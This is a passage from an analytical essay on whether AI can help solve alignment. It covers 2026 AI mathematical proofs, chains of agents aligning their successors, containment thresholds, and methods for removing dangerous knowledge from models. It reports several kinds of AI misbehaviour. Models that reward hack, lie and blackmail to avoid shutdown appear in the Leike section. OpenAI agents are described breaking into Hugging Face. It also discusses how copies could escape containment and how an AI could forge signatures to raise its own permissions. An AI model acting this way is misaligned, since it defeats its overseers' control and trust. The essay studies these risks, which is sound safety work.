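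Bengio and colleagues replied in 2025 that a scientist can model agents without being an agent. That is plausible, but it only addresses what the AI would be inclined to do. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act, and wants to limit only the goals and the means. A successful Scientist AI could therefore still be too capable to contain. Someone who stole it could choose a goal and ask it, at each step, which action would most likely achieve that goal. LawZero's guarantees don't rule this out, since they allow people to use the predictor as part of an agent.

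Drexler's services could avoid some of this, because an AI that searches for ways to reduce sycophancy hardly needs to model agents. But checking for scheming does require modelling agents, and if the model under investigation is good at strategy, the system that predicts its behaviour probably has to understand strategy about as well as it does.

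## What AI's mathematical results show about general ability

Mathematics is a good test of these arguments. Ngo and Yudkowsky both made predictions about it in 2021, and in 2026 AI solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. People can also check an AI's work more reliably in mathematics than in any other subject.

### Yudkowsky's remarks in 2021

Early in his dialogue with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's view of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that he would be "extremely interested" if some pivotal act required only an AI that proved theorems, without having to explain them to people. He didn't know how to build even that AI without killing everybody, but he said that building it would then become the obvious thing to work on.

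Yudkowsky then imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. The conjecture says roughly that if a + b = c and the three whole numbers share no factors, they rarely all consist of small primes repeated many times. He said there would then be a "plausible though not certain road to saving the world". People could try to build a "shallow mind" that learned a huge number of simple proof patterns through self-play and searched very deeply, without ever understanding mathematics as well as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. He denied that helping to solve alignment had "any significant overlap" with producing such a proof "without thinking too deeply about it".

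Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while still far from general, and thought Yudkowsky disagreed. On 25 September, in the comments on Ngo's written case, Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine with something proving the Riemann Hypothesis before the world ends". He was "not so fine" with an AI designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem. He added that it was no coincidence that nanomachinery offered a path to a pivotal act and proving the Riemann hypothesis didn't.

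Yudkowsky wasn't predicting that a superhuman mathematician would be safe. "Before the world ends" could mean a month before, and the ABC example is about a shallow system. He also told Ngo that proving theorems has more in common with manipulating people than Ngo thought.

### What AI proved in 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. These zeros (inputs at which the function equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spread out. In August 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but showed that at least 67.2% of these zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. The next month an internal OpenAI model settled a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. According to Scientific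 American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, this was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved.

On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the results, or about 234, as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and another 14 had needed repairs, which is normal in difficult mathematics.

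On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

OpenAI's October release had already included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through that proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, and that one mathematician called its implications "staggering".

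In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the blogger djbinder writes that AIs, or people relying heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months. In mid-2025, the big news was that AI had matched the world's best high-school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results (21%), so AI was not mainly solving problems that a single counterexample could settle.

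### General models, with and without guidance

Claude is a general model that people use for programming and office work as well as mathematics, whereas AlphaZero could only play board games. OpenAI attributed its October results to an unreleased model, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. People use general models this way, although OpenAI may have trained this one heavily on mathematics. Lean checked many of the proofs, but the model found them.

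Proving the Riemann hypothesis took more human help. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter about AI in science, cites a description of Alpöge's work with Claude as months of repeated, expert-guided effort. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Alpöge recalls combining two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting and steering Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. Most of the October results needed no such guidance. Leech and colleagues estimate that each used about three hours of computing on an ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscription, very roughly $100 to $1,000.

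Ngo was therefore right that AI could become superhuman at proving theorems without first causing a catastrophe, but the systems that did it were less narrow than he expected. It is less clear whether they are the shallow minds of Yudkowsky's example. According to one number theorist, the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which fits Yudkowsky's picture of an enormous memory and a deep search. But Alpöge credits Claude with surprising choices at important steps. Mathematicians may be able to judge how deep the ideas are once they understand the proof. That could take a while, since a written version would run to about 60,000 pages, by Alpöge's corrected estimate in Landymore's *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

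### Weaknesses in cryptography

In October the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's new results, though he expected some of the ideas behind them to have practical value eventually. Mathematical findings can also bear on security. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They didn't name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

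It is unclear from outside how serious the weaknesses are. The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. But they are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) compares two US government notices from 2 December. One, from the National Security Agency alone, described a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, while the other, issued jointly by three federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat.

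A weakness can greatly reduce the work an attack takes without making the attack practical. If breaking a cipher should take 2¹²⁸ steps, an attacker who can do a billion billion steps a second would need about ten trillion years. With a flaw that cut the work to 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the attack would still take about 40,000 years, but with one that cut it to 2⁷⁰, it would take about twenty minutes. All three figures are invented, and the companies have published none of their own.

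These findings are evidence that mathematical ability can create a security risk. Much of cryptography relies on certain mathematical problems being too hard to solve, so an AI that gets better at mathematics may also get better at attacking cryptography, even if nobody trains it to break into computers. Operators often rely on cryptography to contain an AI. They use it to protect passwords and to create digital signatures, which confirm that a command or software update came from them. An AI that could forge these signatures might be able to give itself new permissions.

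But the announcement doesn't show that every AI with superhuman mathematical ability could escape containment. The companies haven't said how much of the work the models did, or whether the same models proved the famous theorems. Both companies test their models' cryptographic abilities, so these models may have been looking for weaknesses because people asked them to. Finding a flaw may also have required skills besides mathematics, such as programming, which general models have. To exploit a flaw, an AI would have to reach a system that uses the vulnerable algorithm, and an isolated computer that only lets out proofs needn't rely on cryptography.

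### Superhuman mathematics without a catastrophe

Three days after the Riemann proof, Snider (2026) argued in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* that the proof supports the plan to automate safety research. Snider's reasons were that superhuman research had arrived before AIs could act widely in the real world, and that Claude had worked on a very hard problem for a long time without doing anything alarming, such as pretending the problem was beyond it or hacking into a university to look for someone else's solution. Snider thinks an AI that can work through 175,000 Lean files might also be able to work through the billions of features inside a neural network.

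Claude's good behaviour is encouraging and counts against an old fear. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a thought experiment, possibly from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computers. Claude did the job without trying anything of the sort. But this is evidence about what Claude was inclined to do, not what it was able to do, because a model that could have escaped but didn't would have left the same record as one that couldn't.

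The order of events is also less reassuring than Snider suggests. In July, four months before the proof, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Snider expects the security measures added afterwards would have stopped Claude from doing something similar.

The absence of a catastrophe also does little to settle the dispute between Ngo and Yudkowsky, because both had allowed for it. Neither stated figures, but if Ngo's view implied a 90% chance that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe and Yudkowsky's implied 60%, the proof should multiply the odds of Ngo's view relative to Yudkowsky's by only 1.5. The proof is much stronger evidence against the view that an AI this good at mathematics would immediately take over.

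Yudkowsky reacted with alarm. In the post that Mowshowitz quotes, he calls the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerous AI. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. He compares the proof to a company announcing a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment, which isn't weapons-grade but shows that the company's process might soon get there. His alarm is consistent with his being "pretty fine" with the idea in 2021, since a canary gives warning before the miners are harmed. His prediction also strengthens Dai's worry that capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment.

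The proof also surprised forecasters. According to Mowshowitz, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had been 2035, and in July it was in the 2040s. Some of those forecasts were out of date, but people had clearly misjudged how close AI was to a well-defined goal. They may be just as wrong about when an AI will be able to defeat a particular form of containment, which is harder to define.

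### Which parts of alignment could be theorems

The way people checked the Riemann proof is a good model for using work from an AI they don't trust, because an AI could be plotting against its operators and still be unable to get a false theorem past the checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Two of these programs have themselves been proven never to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory. The Lean and Mathlib communities ran these checks on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

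Some parts of alignment could take this form:

| Problem | What an AI might prove | What people would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Secure software | A program in this sandbox can't change any file outside it | Hardware flaws, and whether the AI could persuade its operators |
| A network's behaviour | No input of up to 1,000 tokens makes this network print a certain password | Kinds of harm that nobody can define exactly |
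| Corrigibility | An agent with goals of a certain kind never gains by resisting shutdown | Whether training produces such an agent |
| Supervision by debate | Under certain rules, the honest debater can always win | Whether human judges and real AIs fit the assumptions |

The password example is a precise statement about a finite number of inputs. With 100,000 possible tokens, there would be about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ full-length inputs, far too many to try, but a superhuman mathematician might find a shortcut. The sandbox example matters most for containment. Mathematical skill may help an AI attack cryptography, but people could also use it to prove that the software confining the AI has no flaws of a specified kind. Such a proof would raise the danger threshold.

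Mathematicians also have thousands of open problems to give an AI. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the ones it received, which was a major success because people could check the correct solutions and ignore the failures. If an AI offered 4,000 plans for aligning a superintelligence and about 6% of them worked, people would need a way to find the roughly 240 that did. Lean can't identify them if the plans depend on how a trained network will behave in new situations. Leech and colleagues noted that even for the mathematical results, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements in OpenAI's release matched the original problems.

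Somebody therefore has to turn alignment into the right theorems first, which takes a kind of fuzzy judgement that AI has not yet shown it can make well. Unlike a proof, a training method that works on one model may also fail on its successor. Yudkowsky's claim that alignment has little in common with proving the ABC conjecture is true of most of the field, but too strong for the problems in the table.

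A commenter on Snider's post suspects that lasting alignment may be far harder than the Riemann hypothesis, or even impossible, in which case a superhuman researcher would report that no solution exists. AI has refuted important conjectures as well as proved them. People might ignore the report if it were only an opinion, but a checked proof that no agent can meet some widely accepted definition of corrigibility would be hard to dismiss. The proof would apply only to that definition, but it could stop companies from relying on a method that can't work.

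## Whether small steps and many copies can replace greater intelligence

Alignment research may not need an AI that is superhuman at anything. Developers could ask an AI to align only the next model, which is a smaller job than aligning a superintelligence. They could also run thousands of fast copies of it and hope that the quantity of work makes up for its lower quality. Either approach would lower the usefulness threshold, and Jan Leike hopes to use both.

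### Aligning one generation at a time

In 2022, while working at OpenAI, Leike proposed the alignment MVP, an AI just good enough to help align its successors. He thought a complete solution to alignment might be too hard for people to find. The MVP wouldn't have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster and try many things in parallel. It also wouldn't need open internet access or have to share all its knowledge, as long as some of what it shared was useful. So the MVP, as Leike first described it, could work under fairly strict containment.

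Leike also saw a drawback. People doing empirical alignment research spend most of their time on the same tasks as other machine-learning researchers, so an AI that could do one kind of research could probably do the other. By the time AI contributed much to alignment, it might already be automating capabilities research too. Leike expected that automation to happen whether or not anyone built an alignment MVP. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the Superalignment team he later co-led at OpenAI gave itself four years to carry out a version of his plan.

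*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes this kind of plan as a chain of agents. People and many copies of Agent N study how to align Agent N+1, then estimate the probability that it isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, they deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. People hand over more of the work as the agents improve, until they act like a funding body judging the results of a grant. The hope is that if each agent is only slightly more capable than the one before, no agent has to align one far more capable than itself.

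The first agent must not be scheming, or it could sabotage everything that follows. If Agent N+1 will do alignment research, people must also estimate whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent N+2. Even an honest agent could fail this second test if its research were too hard to follow.

In *Alignment is not solved*, from January 2026, Leike is more optimistic than he has ever been. Early in 2025 he was nervous because developers had begun training models much more heavily by trial and error. The resulting models cheated on tests and lied, and most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. He wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic, which he now says aged badly. His team made some training data to counter blackmail and similar behaviour, which fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. His main lesson is that simple interventions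 work very well.

Claude was also taking over more of the research. By the end of 2025 it was writing almost all of the team's research code, reading most of the transcripts, and had passed the interview that tests applicants' ability to come up with research ideas. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The tools therefore helped a lot, but were far from able to replace the other 75–90%.

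Leike argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too. MIRI might grant this but reply that humans would need several generations. Leike also assumes that people will be able to follow the AI's work, which may not stay true for long, as the length of the Riemann proof suggests. The AIs that do alignment research may be far ahead of people in some skills and behind in others, and people may struggle to follow the work that relies on the skills where the AIs are ahead.

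Others doubt that current models are trustworthy enough to start the chain. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) rejects the idea that alignment is already good enough for AIs to "take it from here", and lists dishonesty and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) among the remaining problems. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* is more positive about current models. Its author, an Anthropic researcher, would probably trust what Claude 3 Opus would want after careful reflection more than what a typical human would want, but he is still very worried about later models.

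### The odds of ten handovers

Small risks add up over a long chain of handovers. A commenter made this point about *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which defends a plan much like Leike's in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. If each handover independently preserves alignment with probability p, the chance that all n succeed is pⁿ. For ten handovers, that chance is about 0.90 if p is 0.99, but only about 0.60 if p is 0.95.

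| Chance that one handover succeeds | All of 10 | All of 20 | All of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Because smaller steps require more handovers, they improve the overall chance of success only if the risk of each handover shrinks faster than the step does. Suppose ten handovers each have a 99% chance of success, and developers replace them with twenty that are half the size. If the risk of each handover also halves, to 0.5%, the overall chance of success stays at about 90%. It rises to 95% if the risk falls to a quarter of its original level, and drops to 82% if the risk doesn't fall at all. The risk might shrink faster than the step if most of it comes from large jumps in ability, but not if it comes from mistakes that people could make at any handover.

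The chance of success also depends on whether people notice failures. If they know they haven't found a way to align the next agent, they can stop and try again, so the dangerous failures are the ones they mistake for successes. Suppose 5% of handovers go wrong, but people catch and repair nine out of ten of those failures. The chance that all ten handovers succeed then rises from about 60% to about 95%.

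The formula also assumes that handovers succeed or fail independently. In practice, the same company would probably use similar tests and closely related models throughout, which can make the odds better than the formula suggests. For example, if the only risk were a hidden flaw that had a 5% chance of existing and would ruin every handover, all ten would succeed with probability 0.95 rather than the formula's 0.60.

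However, correlated errors also make it much harder to reach 0.95 in the first place. Suppose every new agent starts with a serious flaw, and each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8% of the time, and the chance of ten good handovers is about 92%. If the reviewers are copies of one model and always miss the same things, all three miss it 20% of the time, and the chance of ten good handovers falls to about 11%. Someone who wrongly assumed that the reviewers were independent would greatly overestimate the chain's safety.

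A commenter on Leike's essay argued that science is trustworthy largely because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model did most of a field's research, the field would lose this protection. The commenter added that people couldn't solve the problem by checking only the difficult judgements, because an agent constantly makes small ones, such as which results to plot and which patterns to mention. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw could also spread through the measures researchers use. Once agents start inventing their own measures of alignment, a mistake in one will affect all later work that tries to improve scores on that measure.

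### Whether there is always a next step

Even if every handover is reliable, an agent has to be able to oversee a successor that can do things it can't. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that developers could start with agents that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take human experts a year, and ask them to build an agent that people can trust with two-year tasks. Many of the one-year agents could work together to grade a single two-year agent. They could also test it on hard forecasting questions from historical data, with the answers hidden from it. The graders would then know the right answers even though they couldn't have worked them out.

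The new agents would then build others that follow instructions in more kinds of situations. On this view, an AI that follows instructions only on familiar research tasks may be enough to start with, provided that building its successor is a similar task. Developers wouldn't need to begin with an AI they would trust with unlimited power.

One commenter doubted that there would always be a suitable next step. They thought more capable AIs would have new kinds of alignment problem, and that solving one might not help much with another. For example, training an overseer not to make up answers makes it a better overseer, but does little to help it stop a model from flattering its users. Another commenter thought any agent able to do a year of valuable research would probably be a general reasoner. It could then ask why it was following instructions at all, a question that might never have come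 up on shorter tasks.

The post replies that as AIs become more capable, they also put more work into overseeing each other. This is a good answer if oversight is mostly time-consuming work, such as reading a hundred thousand transcripts, but it is much less convincing if the next problem requires an idea that none of the overseers has had.

### How much research money could buy

AI labour is already cheap. In an Anthropic experiment, automated alignment researchers cost about $22 an hour each to run. At that price, $1 million buys about 45,000 hours, or about 23 years of work at 2,000 hours a year. Running 10,000 such agents day and night would cost about $1.9 billion a year. However, these agents do not match the best human researchers, and experiments on large models could cost far more than the agents that design them.

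*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* considers 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed. The post argues that within months they could do far more research than the whole field has done to date. The arithmetic supports this. The emulations would do 100,000 researcher-years of work each year. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers in the world in 2023. If 300 people had worked on alignment for ten years, the emulations could match their 3,000 researcher-years in 11 days.

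But a year of labour can produce different amounts of progress. In 2022 Leike wondered what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future model would look like, or the best of a million. If the quality of its ideas follows a normal distribution, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Ten thousand times as many ideas only about doubles the gain over the average idea. A model whose average idea was 2.4 standard deviations better could do as well with 100 ideas as the weaker model does with a million.

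Somebody also has to recognise the best idea. Like Christiano, Leike expects judging research to be easier than doing it, as he told 80,000 Hours in 2023. But if reviewers' scores correlate at only 0.5 with the true quality of the ideas, the idea they choose from a million will on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean, slightly worse than what a perfect reviewer would find among 100. Better judgement can therefore help as much as a huge increase in labour. Generating more ideas would help more than these figures suggest if a few ideas were enormously better than the rest, as they may be in science.

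Some research steps also have to happen in order. Nobody can test a theory before someone has thought of it, and adding agents doesn't shorten a month-long training run. A researcher who works ten times faster can do ten years of thinking along one line in a year, but extra copies don't speed up that thinking. The post accepts that this could be a serious problem and suggests that AIs might help arrange a pause in AI development to give the research more time.

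### Village idiots and Einstein

Sometimes no amount of ordinary work produces the necessary insight. A million people who struggled with school physics would probably not have discovered general relativity, even in a century. Yudkowsky often compares a village idiot with Einstein, though usually to make a different point. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he puts them close together on a scale that runs from a mouse to far beyond Einstein, because he thinks the difference between them is tiny compared with the range of possible minds.

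He made an exception when he told Ngo that he worried less about an AI at the village idiot's level than about one at Einstein's. That remark was about danger, not about what many copies could achieve. But if alignment needs an AI at Einstein's level, there is a strong objection to relying on many copies, since any number of copies of the safer AI could not solve it and even one copy of an AI that could might already be dangerous.

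Supporters of the plan can reply that they propose using capable researchers, not village idiots. The post's emulations are of the best researchers alive, and Leike wants an AI about as good at alignment research as his own team. Scientists who were very good but weren't Einstein have also made a great deal of progress. The post rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the AI would have to surpass humanity's geniuses. It argues that AIs people can trust with year-long research tasks, or thousands of them working together, would be enough.

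Another difficulty is that AI may not stay near the human level for long, as Yudkowsky's scale suggests. In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed, without much confidence, that the period of roughly human-level AI would last less than five years. Ten handovers in five years would leave six months for each. A team of fast copies could do a lot of research in that time, but the people who had to check it would still work at human speed.

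Copies also share blind spots. Suppose each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding some crucial idea in a year. If these chances are independent, 1,000 copies have a 63% chance of finding it, and 10,000 are almost certain to. But if there is a 30% chance that training has left all of them unable to think of it, no number of copies can raise the chance of finding it above 70%. Using models from several companies might help, although those models learn from much of the same text.

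### When the copies work together

More labour can lower the level of intelligence at which AIs become dangerous, as well as the level at which they become useful. If 1% of the 10,000 fast emulations worked on escaping, they would put in 1,000 researcher-years of effort each year. They might find a way out even if none of them could alone. A team that does centuries of research in a few weeks is arguably a superhuman system, even if its members are ordinary.

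Using many copies could narrow the gap between the capability needed to solve alignment and the capability needed to escape containment. Agents can easily divide up the search for security flaws, and they quickly find out whether an attack works. Extra copies may therefore help more with escaping than with deciding whether the next model is safe, which depends on judgements that nobody can check as quickly.

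Developers can also make an AI more capable without training a new one by running more copies of it. Yudkowsky told Ngo that the AI that kills people would probably be one that its developers can make more dangerous by turning up a dial, such as the number of GPUs it runs on. If developers assess one copy of Agent N and then deploy 10,000, they may have taken a much larger step than they intended. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* argues that alignment research must deal with vast numbers of agents as well as the behaviour of one model in one conversation.

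*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* asks whether 1,000 emulations of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. They probably would not, if the researcher really is trustworthy, but they could still be too capable to contain, whatever they wanted. The argument also assumes that developers can already make an AI as trustworthy as that researcher, and they have no reliable way to do so.

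Copies can also monitor each other. In the comments, the post's author said that in his experience, models that rarely scheme will usually report other models that scheme, so using them as monitors removes most of the risk. This is reassuring about occasional misbehaviour by single agents. It is less reassuring about a large group with a shared motive, and in July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face.

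### The golden middle

In *Links For February 2026* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls Leike's plan "the best hope" and says it depends on two assumptions. The first is that there is a "golden middle", where AIs are simple enough for people to align fully and smart enough to do useful research on aligning superintelligence. The second is that current alignment is deep. A shallowly aligned model might behave well in the situations it was trained for, but quite differently when thousands of copies were running a research programme with little supervision.

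Small steps and many copies both make a golden middle more likely, because they reduce how smart each AI has to be. But Alexander's golden middle is about which AIs people can align, not which they can contain. An AI in it could still be able to escape, as long as people could trust it not to. Developers who weren't sure their first agent was aligned would need one that was also below the danger threshold, even with all its copies running. Leike's evidence that alignment is improving comes mainly from audits of one model at a time, and a shallowly aligned model could do well in those too.

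## How dangerous knowledge and skills are removed from a model

In his 2021 dialogue with Ngo, Yudkowsky guessed that the first workable alignment solution, if anyone found one, would be about 98% "don't think about all these topics that we do not absolutely need", meaning topics close to very dangerous inventions. The other 2% would be thinking about a dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills everyone. An AI that does alignment research wouldn't need to think about virology or nuclear physics, but deception and the design of AI systems would fall in the 2% because the research is partly about them.

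Removing an AI's knowledge of virology would leave it with one fewer way to do serious harm if it escaped, but it could still escape. Developers would also like to remove the skills it could use to escape, but Yudkowsky's example of the red and blue cars suggests that they can't do this when a dangerous skill is too similar to a useful one. Researchers have mostly tested removal on facts, which are easier to isolate than skills.

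### Lacking an ability and declining to use it

"Don't think about" could describe an AI that knows how to make a virus more infectious but avoids the subject, or one that doesn't know how. Ordinary safety training produces the first kind, because it teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, cites an argument that this training often only adds a "wrapper" around what the model can do. A cleverly worded prompt or a little more training can get past it. Refusal also depends on the AI's inclinations, which its developers don't yet trust.

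It can be very hard to tell from a model's behaviour whether an ability is absent or only suppressed. Lee, Foote and colleagues showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) with two small language models, one that had learned English and Korean and one that had learned only English. They trained the bilingual model to copy the other's outputs on text in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they then taught both models Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster because it had kept an ability that its outputs no longer showed.

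For this reason, researchers usually judge a removal method by how much retraining it takes to bring the ability back. They mostly have in mind people who download a model and retrain it to do harm. A confined AI couldn't retrain itself unless its work gave it access to its own parameters, the numbers that store what a model has learned. But its developers would probably keep training it to do its job better, and might accidentally restore a dangerous ability.

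### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to filter dangerous material out of the training text and train a new model on the rest. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues built a two-stage filter for *Deep Ignorance* (2025). The first stage flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list based on papers about dangerous biology. In the second, a small classifier reads the flagged documents and keeps those it judges harmless. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every flagged document, more than 8% of the total.

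The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than an unfiltered one, but about as well on other subjects. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, over ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. More training on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore any of the knowledge.

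O'Brien's team concedes that 10,000 steps is not very many. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get, since the WMDP data and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

Anthropic got a weaker result when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from its training data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). The new model scored 30.8% on WMDP questions, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered one. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The filtered model's scores in general knowledge, code and prose did not fall significantly. Anthropic described the model only as medium-sized and didn't test whether retraining would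 restore the knowledge.

A dangerous passage can also appear in a mostly harmless document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered the training data token by token. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping biology. In one version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was then as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents only made it as bad as one trained with about 1/30. The token-filtered models did little better than guessing on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

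Developers of biological models already filter training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of the model's dangerous abilities by retraining it on those genomes.

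### Unlearning after training

Retraining a large model is expensive, so many researchers have tried to change a finished one instead. Unlearning alters the model's parameters using some text on the subject to remove and some on subjects to keep. A well-known method from 2024, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction whenever it processes the dangerous text, while keeping its activity on harmless text close to what it was before.

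Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried nine unlearning methods on recent open models. RMU worked best on the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. It lowered the model's WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 44.1% without lowering its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio.

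The improvement didn't last. Jin's team trained the model on another 250 million tokens of ordinary data that left out the life sciences, and its score went back up to 78.3%. RMU's effect lasted somewhat better on the smaller Gemma 4, where the score rose from 29.2% to 60.8%, still well below the original 78.9%.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites a case in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that the unlearning method RMU had suppressed. One reason may be that some unlearning methods leave the model's parameters where small changes undo the effect. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes a newer method that makes relearning less effective but does not prevent it.

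Unlearning can also make a model worse at harmless tasks. The survey describes models that learned to give poorer answers whenever words from the dangerous text came up, even in an innocent question. An AI that had unlearned hacking in this way might struggle to review ordinary code that mentions passwords.

### Routing knowledge into removable parts

Another approach, gradient routing, lets the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in a part that developers can later delete. After each training example, a calculation called the gradient determines how to adjust every parameter. Gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments, depending on the example's subject.

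In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used a version called selective gradient masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved part changed. For some articles on other subjects, they switched that part off so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. The remaining text had no labels and trained the whole model as usual. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

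The method made training on general subjects 5–6% less efficient, but the model knew less biology than a model of equal general ability trained on filtered data. Restoring its biology knowledge to normal took 350 steps of retraining, compared with 50 for a model that had gone through RMU. Those steps used 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as the original training data contained, so the model had to relearn most of the subject.

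Gradient masking also works well despite mistakes in the labels. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly changes that part too. In a test on a smaller model learning English and Spanish, 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, and the rest of the model learned only as much Spanish from them as it normally would from about one million.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Developers can switch each module on or off, so a single training run gives 16 versions of the model. They could give an AI the cybersecurity module only when its research required it. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, switching a module off worked about as well as filtering, and both methods removed more as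 the models grew. However, Roland's team retrained the models on only about half a million tokens per subject. The team also doesn't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Both of these methods require training a model from scratch. Jin's team developed a method called REX for already trained models made up of many small networks, called experts, with a router that chooses a few of them for each token. REX adds new experts to each layer and trains them on the dangerous text, while training only the original experts on general text. The developers then delete the new experts and use a light version of RMU to remove the dangerous knowledge that remains. This lowered Qwen3.5's WMDP-Bio score to 32.4% and its MMLU score by about five percentage points.

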